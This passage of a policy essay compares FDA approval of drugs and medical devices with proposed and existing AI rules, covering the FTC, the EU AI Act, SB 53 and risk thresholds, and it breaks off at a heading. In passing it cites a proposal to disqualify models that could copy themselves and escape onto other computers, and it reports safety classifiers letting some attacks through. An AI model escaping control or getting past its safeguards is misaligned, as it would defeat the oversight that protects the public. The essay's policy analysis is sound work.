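Congress set up the medical device review system in 1976 and made the proof required depend on the device's risk. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes to market. The maker of a high-risk device, such as one that keeps a patient alive, needs premarket approval and must demonstrate independently that the device is safe and effective. A low- or moderate-risk device can get 510(k) clearance if a similar device, called the predicate, is already legally on sale. If there is no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review.

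For 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective. Its technology can differ, as long as the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The maker can't sell the device until the FDA issues an order, which usually takes 90 days, according to an archived FDA page. As in drug law, the maker bears the burden of proof and loses if its evidence falls short, but it only has to prove equivalence to an existing device.

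UpDoc's maker applied on 29 September 2025 and received clearance 85 days later, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The predicate was the d-Nav System, according to a copy of the decision summary on the website of the consultancy Innolitics. Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm calculates UpDoc's insulin doses, while the language model only handles the conversation, and that the FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. This design probably made the comparison much easier, because a chatbot that chose the dose itself would have little in common with a calculator.

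Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market by comparison with an existing device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 (96.7%) had 510(k) clearance and only three had premarket approval. It found six randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked at every AI device on the FDA's list by December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Three measured something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

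These counts probably understate the evidence, because the researchers relied on links in the FDA's public summaries and companies can run studies without registering them. Survival is also the wrong endpoint for some devices. Software that measures a heart chamber as accurately as a technician but faster doesn't need a mortality trial to show that it's useful. But a hospital that wants to know whether an AI device will make its patients healthier usually won't find a public trial to consult.

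A comparison is also only as good as the evidence for the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and so on back to one that nobody tested in a trial. The FDA can break such chains by ruling that a device may no longer serve as a predicate, which it has done for 1,758 devices since 1976, 1,477 of them since 2012.

Recalls give some idea of how well the system works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other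 ways, so validation may not explain the whole difference. Recalls also deal only with faults, so a device that works as designed but helps nobody stays on sale.

This applies only to products that count as medical devices. Epic sold its Sepsis Model without FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which the model, used in more than half of American hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness advice. The company said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

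### A "board exam" for generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper says it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative AI medical device. A tester can give a program that reads X-rays a representative set of X-rays, but patients can type anything into a chatbot, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Exams for doctors can't cover every possible patient either, so the FDA is considering testing these devices roughly as the medical profession tests doctors. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) calls the first stage a "board exam", after the tests American doctors take to qualify in a specialty.

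Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describe how the process might work:

1. The maker rates each function of the device on two scales: how far it directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the device is only giving information.
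2. The maker tests the finished product, not just the model beneath it, on up to ten kinds of competence. These include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and coping with different accents. It sets the pass marks in advance, and the examiners must be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. An examiner could itself be a language model.
3. The maker confirms the result in practice. It could run the device on past patients' data, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from staff. It could also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study.
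4. After the device goes on sale, the maker keeps checking it, for example by repeating the exam.

The FDA's scheme bears on the triage problem with ChatGPT Health, whose makers say it is not intended for diagnosis. Under the scheme, adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily make an answer less directive. The agency would also count errors in both directions, so a chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would fail. The same evaluation would therefore test for both benefit and hazard. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't say which functions count as devices, so it doesn't settle whether a general health chatbot would need to be evaluated.

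Current models are good at exams, so the third step matters most. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone. Actors playing patients who leave out important symptoms would reveal much of that gap, which written questions would miss. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much confirmation each level of risk would require. According to Innolitics, the agency also concedes that some of these studies may not be large enough to measure effectiveness in the traditional way.

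The pass mark is just as undecided. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician. If the median clinician misses 4% of emergencies and a panel misses 1%, a device that misses 3% would pass the median standard and fail the panel standard. The stricter standard also takes more testing. By the rule of three, ruling out a 4% miss rate takes about 75 emergencies without a miss, while ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300. The panel seems the right comparison for a patient who would otherwise see a doctor that afternoon, but even the median clinician may be too demanding a standard for someone who can't get an appointment for a month.

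The paper's most important question may be whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA submissions, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch examines one version of a product on one group of patients, and that paying for it can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring would continue as the product changed. This is a convincing argument for monitoring a product like ChatGPT Health, whose underlying models change, but a weaker one for requiring less evidence before sale, because the first patients would be using the device while the maker found out whether it worked.

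None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposal, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA paper drew hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access or discourage investment. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The key guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on them. In the meantime, Covington sees no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

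### A pilot that postpones proof of effectiveness

The FDA is letting a few companies prove effectiveness later. In its TEMPO pilot, the agency agrees not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale, when a company offers a digital device through a particular Medicare programme for chronic disease. The FDA acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

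FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits the pilot to devices without the potential for serious risk to patients and requires a clinician to supervise the treatment. The FDA would like to see data showing that the device is "adequately safe" and supporting "a reasonable expectation" that it could help. Companies then collect data from real patients and are expected to apply eventually for ordinary authorisation. The pilot has room for up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of medicine.

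This arrangement resembles the drug law of 1938, except that the FDA expects TEMPO's companies to prove effectiveness eventually and limits how many patients a useless product can reach in the meantime.

By 21 August the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that one of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. The choice is surprising because the pilot excludes serious risk, and some people with depression are suicidal and could be kept from a better therapy by a useless one. The supervising clinician is the main protection for patients against this risk.

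The data may also be hard to interpret. The FDA's list of useful information includes performance goals and a statistical plan, but not a comparison group. Many people with depression improve over a few months whatever treatment they get, so without a comparison group, a company could collect two years of data and still be unable to show that its device works.

### Evidence behind an advertisement

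Most AI products are not medical devices, and no American agency checks whether they work before they go on sale. Advertising law comes closest to requiring their sellers to prove efficacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treats a factual claim about a product as an implied promise that the seller has evidence for it. Under the agency's 1984 policy statement, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before making it. A favourable test done later doesn't excuse an advertiser that had no evidence at the time.

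The FTC decides how much evidence an advertising claim needs by considering the harm the claim would do if false, the good it would do if true, the cost of the evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company needs to have those tests.

The agency applied this rule to an AI product in April 2025. Workado sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the detector for academic writing, and that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. Random guessing would average 50%. Workado settled, and the order bars it from making accuracy claims about such software without reliable evidence.

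The case shows how much an efficacy rule can do without an approval agency. Some of Workado's customers wanted to know whether a student or an employee had cheated, so a wrong answer could have hurt someone who never saw the advertisement. The FTC only had to examine the claim and the evidence behind it, without finding anyone who had been hurt.

But a seller with no evidence for its claims can start selling anyway and continue until the FTC notices. If the case goes to court, the FTC has to prove that the seller's evidence was inadequate. The duty to have evidence also covers only what the seller claims, so the developer of a general-purpose model can avoid most of it by keeping its claims vague.

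### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, policing and deciding who gets public benefits, along with AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider (usually the developer) must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance to suit the intended purpose.

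This is close to a duty to prove fitness for purpose, and it protects people who never chose the product. It would probably cover a benefit-fraud detector like Michigan's. The provider must complete an assessment before sale and can't lawfully put a system on the market without the evidence.

The Act's accuracy requirement is weak because it doesn't say what level of accuracy is appropriate, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own system. A provider could choose overall accuracy as its measure and print "95%" in the instructions for a fraud detector, even if most of the people it flags are innocent. Regulators could object that the measure didn't suit the purpose, but by then the system would already be in use.

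The Act also doesn't require the provider to show that the system benefits anyone. Accuracy isn't enough to show this, because a system that accurately predicts which pupils will drop out helps them only if the school can act on the prediction.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties begin on 2 August 2026 for most of the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that would spell out the duties were not ready. On that timetable, a company selling hiring software in December 2026 would not yet have to show that the software was accurate.

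### Laws on severe hazards

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by attacking them. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

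None of these duties requires the developer to get permission or to prove that the risk is below a given level. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer. A company that signs it agrees to set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance, to release a model only if the risks are within that limit, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that conclusion, much like a safety case. But the company doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report before release. Meta refused to sign the code.

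California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle such risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

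A developer that concludes its new model carries a substantial risk of helping someone build a biological weapon can still release it without breaking SB 53, if its framework permits the release and it publishes an honest summary. The law makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

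New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that dropped this ban and brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even the original ban would not have made developers prove that their models were safe, because the state's attorney general would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable.

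| Rule | What the company needs | Who judges the evidence | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance | Proof that the device is at least as safe and effective as an older one | The FDA, before sale | No sale |
| TEMPO pilot | Safety data and a reasonable expectation of benefit | The FDA, before the device enters the pilot | The company can prove effectiveness later |
| FTC advertising rule | A reasonable basis for each factual claim | The FTC, if it investigates | Sales continue until the FTC acts |
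| EU rules for high-risk systems | Accuracy appropriate to the purpose | Usually the provider, before sale | No lawful sale, once the rules apply |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Tests, and measures to reduce risk | The developer, then the Commission | Release can go ahead, with fines or restrictions later |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A published framework and risk assessment | The developer | A fine for failing to publish |

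The rules about whether products work are stricter about missing evidence than the rules about catastrophes. The maker of an insulin app can't sell it through the ordinary route if the evidence on it is unclear, whereas a developer with unclear evidence on whether a model could help a terrorist can say so in a published report and release the model.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several proposals would change that default. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He said a model should be disqualified if, for example, it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent experts to check whether each model met the safety thresholds. He did not suggest that a developer should also have to show that its model was useful.

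*Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a system in detail. It would apply to any model whose training was due to exceed a large threshold of computing power:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, its timetable, the abilities it expects at each stage and its security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, it draws up a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
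3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy it, along with continuing duties.

The proposal is clear about who has the burden of proof and what happens if they don't meet it, but it is harder to settle what the developer must prove and to what standard. According to *Certified Safe*, one of the main challenges is that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready, or reliable experiments for testing them. An agency set up before researchers solved these problems would have to either reject every model or approve models on weak evidence.

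Its history of the FDA mentions the effectiveness rule of 1962, but the system it proposes would test only for safety, partly because its main model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An aeroplane's performance and safety largely coincide, since one that climbs too slowly may hit something. An airline also doesn't need a regulator to tell it whether a plane is useful, because it can see that from its own accounts. A tenant whose landlord buys screening software has no similar way to find out whether the software is useful.

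In October 2026, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI companies should have to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). He said a drug company spends about a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and thought AI should face at least the same requirement. But much of that money pays for testing whether drugs work, including many that turn out not to, and Hinton asked AI companies to prove only safety.

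*Certified Safe* lists Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the supporters of approval regulation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

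A power to block is weaker than a licence if training can go ahead until officials object. The waiting period has a similar limitation. Like the sixty-day clock in the 1938 drug law, it gives officials time to find a problem, but a model with unclear evidence could go ahead because the time ran out. To put the burden on the developer, the law would have to extend the wait until the developer has made its case.

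All four proposals focus on hazards and leave out efficacy. This is reasonable for the underlying models, since even the AI Now Institute doubts that FDA-style efficacy rules suit them, and a useless model poses little danger to the public.

Without evidence of efficacy, an AI regulator could not weigh a model's risks against its benefits, as the FDA can for drugs using trial results. If a model had a small chance of helping an attacker, the regulator would have to either apply a fixed limit on risk, however useful the model was, or take the developer's word that the benefits justified the risk. A developer can at least be held to a fixed limit, but its word is the kind of evidence that drug law stopped allowing in 1962.

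### Why the American government refused

The federal government has twice rejected the idea of an FDA for AI since Kevin Hassett compared AI models with FDA drugs in May. On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (interview summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He objected that a central agency would slow progress and force developers to hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model, and said that the administration did not want to pick winners and losers.

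Only weeks earlier, however, the same government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, despite having no licensing system. For the two companies, this was in one way worse than licensing, because no published rule specified what they had to prove to release their models. But the government interfered with only a few models, while a licensing agency would have made every covered developer wait.

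David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave fuller reasons against an approval process for AI at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) presents his remarks as the American position. He said that new drugs and aircraft can take years to approve, while AI companies release new models every two months, and that AI is "too dynamic and fast-moving for that type of approach". He predicted that models would queue like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles.

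The speed argument is strongest against requiring proof of efficacy, which the proposals leave out. A year-long trial of whether a product helps patients could easily end after the model inside it has been replaced. Tests for hazards can be much faster. In RAND's follow-up experiment, Claude Code finished each of the hacking challenges in under an hour. Careful testing of a new model takes far longer than that, and outside reviewers spent three months on Google DeepMind's safety case. An agency could therefore still cause serious delays, though it would not need the years that a drug takes.

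Sacks also argued that the founders of Google and Meta could not have got through an approval process when they were starting out. This is a good reason to exempt small companies, which *Certified Safe* tries to do with its threshold. Even in 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would not need a licence, although a delay in licensing that model would affect it. The threshold is crude, as *Certified Safe* accepts, and could cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones that need less computing power.

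His alternative is to rely on existing laws and agencies, and to regulate products once they have succeeded and people understand their effects better. The laws he listed include those on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products. Most of them apply after someone has suffered harm, which is reasonable for a product whose faults appear gradually and can be fixed. Acting after the harm gives much less protection against a cyberattack or an epidemic. The existing agencies include the FDA, which has for years required AI companies to get permission to sell devices. This has not ended the trade in AI devices, though the FDA has usually required far less of their makers than of drug companies.

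Sacks was open to some duties on developers, namely transparency, disclosure and audits, which are roughly what California already requires.

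## Weighing benefits, hazards and the cost of delay

The drug law of 1938 mentioned only safety, but officials had to consider whether a lifesaving drug worked before they could call it safe. Insulin can kill someone who takes too much of it, yet the FDA never treated it as an unsafe drug. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the agency's commissioner testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have forced insulin, nitroglycerin and sulfanilamide off the market.

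The FDA now weighs benefits against risks openly for every new drug. According to its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, and whether a warning, a lower dose or a narrower group of patients would reduce the risk. They tolerate less risk in preventive medicines because the people who take them may be healthy.

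Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000. The FDA should probably approve it if it also prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, but should refuse if it only prevents 20 mild headaches. If nobody has tested whether the drug works, a reviewer can't weigh the harm against the benefit, and more data on liver failure won't help. The same is true of a chatbot that wrongly reassures 1 in 1,000 people with chest pain. It might be well worth having if it sends 20 others to hospital who would have stayed at home, but only a test of its benefits can show whether it does.

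If benefits can justify risks, a company gains as much from exaggerating a benefit as from hiding a harm. A regulator that weighs benefits against risks therefore has to check the evidence on both equally carefully.

### When other people bear the risk

The FDA's method works best when the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk. Opioid painkillers can also harm people other than the patient. In its draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), the agency says it considers the risk to children, teenagers and visitors in a patient's home, as well as misuse and overdose more widely. It asks companies for evidence from surveys, emergency departments, poison control centres and social media.

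These harms can outweigh the benefit to patients. In June 2017, the FDA (2017) asked Endo Pharmaceuticals to withdraw the opioid painkiller Opana ER. People were injecting it, and health officials linked this practice to the spread of HIV and hepatitis C. It was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid from sale because of the public health effects of abuse.

Opioids do harm often enough for officials to count the cases, but catastrophic misuse of an AI model would be rare or might never happen, so a regulator would have to rely on estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth $50 a year to each of 100 million users, or $5 billion in total, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it in an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is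 $1 billion a year, one fifth of the benefits.

This calculation leaves out who gains and who loses. The users get the $5 billion, while many of the dead might never have used the model. The trade would be fairer if outsiders also benefited, for instance from vaccines that scientists developed with the model. It would also be fairer if the developer could compensate the victims, but at $10 million a life it would owe $1 trillion, which no company could pay.

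People accept some risks so that others can benefit. Aircraft occasionally crash into houses, and few people think this is a reason to ban flying. But a plane crash does limited damage, and an airline can insure against it. Benefit to users is a reasonable justification for a hazard of that kind, but a poor one for a hazard that could kill 100,000 people at once, even if the average outcome looks favourable. A regulator could set a limit on risk that no benefit can override, and weigh benefits against risks only below that limit.

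### Chauncey Starr's limits

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out how much risk a society accepts. He compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as driving and flying, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. If that were right, a rule that let AI users face a 1 in 1,000 risk might let non-users face only a 1 in a million risk.

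The figure of 1,000 is doubtful. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that the curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and for one of them, natural hazards, Starr had estimated no benefit. He had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. But later surveys support his general idea, finding that Americans object more to risks they did not choose and cannot control.

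Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk that people accept in daily life. Engineers would aim for a much lower target to allow for errors in their estimates. The abstract gives this target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths per million, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. Starr also wanted people living near a plant to receive compensating benefits, paid for as an operating cost.

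Starr's upper bound is far too loose for an AI model that could affect a whole country. In the United States, with about 340 million people, it would allow 34,000 deaths a year. The hypothetical model above causes an average of 0.3 deaths per million people a year if all its victims are American. That rate is far below the upper bound but above both versions of the lower target, so the developer could release the model only if the upper bound were the limit.

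A rate per person is also the same whether 100 people die every year or 100,000 die once in 1,000 years. Risk analysts therefore distinguish individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A hazard limit for AI would need to cover societal risk, for example by capping the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It would also need to cover all models together, because 20 models that each just met the limit could create 20 times the permitted risk.

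Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's upper bound as an example of an explicit threshold, but are more interested in who should set it. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies do both, and that the companies promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number.

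An explicit number for tolerable risk lets engineers calculate how reliable safeguards must be. Suppose an attack would succeed once every two years without safeguards, and the public will tolerate one every 10,000 years. The safeguards then have to reduce the risk 5,000-fold. That corresponds to level 3 of 4 on an engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, at which safeguards fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the times they are needed. Anthropic's first classifiers, which let through 4.4% of attacks in one test, would reach only level 1. The comparison is rough because the scale was not designed to account for attackers who search for weaknesses.

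Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a company should not decide alone how much risk strangers must bear. They are less convincing when they link the current emphasis on societal risk to autocratic values. They themselves write that democracies consider both kinds of risk, and voters have good reason to care about an event that could kill thousands of people.

### When one score counts both ways

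Weighing benefits against hazards is even harder when the same test result is evidence of both. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with ten serious, undiscovered flaws, and a new AI model can find eight of them. The model's developer can present this result as proof of efficacy, because the program's maker could use the model to find and fix those flaws. But the result is equally good evidence that an attacker could use the model to find eight ways into the hospitals' computers.

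Whether the model does more good than harm depends largely on who uses it first. Suppose attackers need two days to turn a flaw into an attack, and hospitals need 30 days to get a fix and install it:

| | Model finds 8 of 10 flaws | Model finds all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model on the same day | 8 flaws open to attack for 28 days | 10 flaws open to attack for 28 days |
| The program's maker gets it 30 days early | 2 flaws left, which the model can't find | No flaws left |

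A model with a higher score could do more good or more harm, and a regulator can't tell from the score which is more likely. To judge that, the regulator would need to know how quickly organisations install fixes, who will have access to the model, and what attackers can already do without it.

A better endpoint would be the number of successful break-ins, because it reflects the model's help to both attackers and defenders. A developer could give a random half of software makers early access and compare the number of break-ins through each half's products. This would measure the benefit of giving defenders a head start, but it could not measure the harm of a general release, because attackers could then use the model against both halves.

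The developer might also try to build a version that helps defenders more than attackers, such as by adding a filter that lets the model find flaws but not write attacks. Opioid makers have similarly tried making pills that are hard to abuse, but the FDA warns that such a pill can lead people to switch from snorting a drug to injecting it, which is more dangerous. A filter on attack code would also do little good if finding the flaw is the hard part and attackers can write the code themselves.

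At a minimum, a developer that cites a score as evidence of usefulness should have to include the same score in its hazard assessment.

### How sure a regulator should be

Even after weighing everything, a regulator will be unsure whether a product is acceptable. How sure it needs to be depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that the product is acceptable, *A* the cost of wrongly approving it, and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing it. Approving has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Approving is therefore better when:

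$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the regulator should approve when it is more than 90% sure (9 ÷ 10) that approval is right. If a wrong approval is 999 times as bad, the regulator needs to be more than 99.9% sure (999 ÷ 1,000).

The effect on the amount of evidence is easiest to see with drugs. Suppose again that 10% of candidate drugs work, and that each trial has 80% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate:

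| Cost of wrong approval to wrong refusal | Approve above | Successful trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | One (78% sure) |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | Two (99.1% sure) |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9% | Three (99.97% sure) |

A 1 to 1 ratio might suit a drug for a deadly disease with no treatment, where the FDA already accepts more uncertainty. A 999 to 1 ratio might suit an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic. An inability argument with four independent premises, each 99% certain, is about 96% certain overall. That is enough at 9 to 1 but far from enough at 999 to 1. To meet the 999 to 1 ratio, each premise would have to be about 99.975% certain.

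At such extreme ratios, the rule requires more precision than anyone has. No reviewer can tell whether a safety case is 99.7% or 99.95% likely to be right, yet whether the product goes on sale depends on the difference. Thousands of clean test results don't solve this problem, because they put an upper bound on how often the model succeeds at the tested task (by the rule of three) but don't give the probability that the testers chose the right task.

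The rule also needs a finite value for *A*, since an infinitely bad catastrophe would require 100% certainty. Because the rule adds losses and gains together, it lets a gain to users offset a loss to outsiders, a problem that a fixed limit is meant to address.

The rule's most important gap in practice may be that it allows only two choices, approval and refusal. Suppose *A* is 90, *R* is 10 and the regulator is 80% sure that a product is acceptable. Approving has an expected loss of 18 (0.2 × 90), and refusing has an expected loss of 8 (0.8 × 10). But suppose a short test would settle the question, and the delay would cause a loss of 1 if the product is acceptable. Testing first then has an expected loss of only 0.8 (0.8 × 1). A regulator can also approve a product for some users, or with conditions. Refusal is the best choice only when further tests would reveal little and no safer form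 of release exists.

### The drugs that arrived late or never

The harm from a wrong refusal is easy to underestimate. The economist Milton Friedman argued that officials who approve a harmful drug face public blame, while hardly anyone notices the people who die because officials kept out a good one. Officials therefore have an incentive to act as though *R* were close to zero.

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the benefits and drawbacks of the 1962 drug law. He reasoned that if companies had been tricking doctors into prescribing useless new drugs, demand for those drugs would fall as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand shortly after drugs went on sale with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that little money had been wasted. But the average number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active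 ingredient) had fallen from 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

According to Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300–400 million a year in lost drugs and information, and about $50 million in weaker competition. On these figures, consumers were $250–350 million a year worse off.

The estimate of the benefit is probably too low, because it assumes doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. The review that began in 1966 supports him, since 70% of the claims it examined still lacked substantial evidence after years of prescribing. Sales may therefore have stayed steady only because doctors continued to believe, wrongly, that a drug worked.

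The cost estimate is also uncertain. The fall in the number of new drugs had several possible causes, and the law also tightened the rules on laboratory tests and experiments on people, so the effectiveness rule may explain only part of it. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those out.

Comparing the United States with Britain helps to separate the effects of American law from causes that affected both countries. Ascik (1978), in *The Drug Regulation Act*, a critical report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes such a comparison by the pharmacologist William Wardell. Of 82 drugs that reached both countries, 43 arrived first in Britain, 25 first in the United States and 14 in both in the same year. Another 77 drugs were on sale only in Britain, and 21 only in the United States. Seidman points out that whether this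 was a loss depends on what the missing drugs were worth.

Some of the delayed drugs were very valuable. Sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, went on sale in France in 1967, but the FDA did not approve it until 1978. An American commission on epilepsy estimated that it could prevent a million seizures a year. The FDA's reviewers were responsible for only part of the delay, because no American company took the drug on until 1974. Ascik, however, blames that late start on the expected cost and trouble of getting approval. Valproate shows that the delays did harm, though two members of Public Citizen's health group may have been right about the number of deaths when they told senators that it was "a myth" that thousands of Americans were dying for lack of foreign drugs.

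Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat later used estimates of the damage done by different diseases to calculate, for each one, the false-positive rate that would minimize total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the best rate was about 24–28%, roughly ten times the FDA's usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2–1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax. On this analysis, the FDA is wrong to use nearly the same standard for diseases in which delay does very different amounts of harm.

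*Peltzman Revisited* uses newer evidence and finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. This strongly supports faster approval, but it is only weak evidence against requiring proof of efficacy, because the companies still ran randomised trials with tens of thousands of people before the FDA let them distribute the vaccines.

### Delay when models last only months

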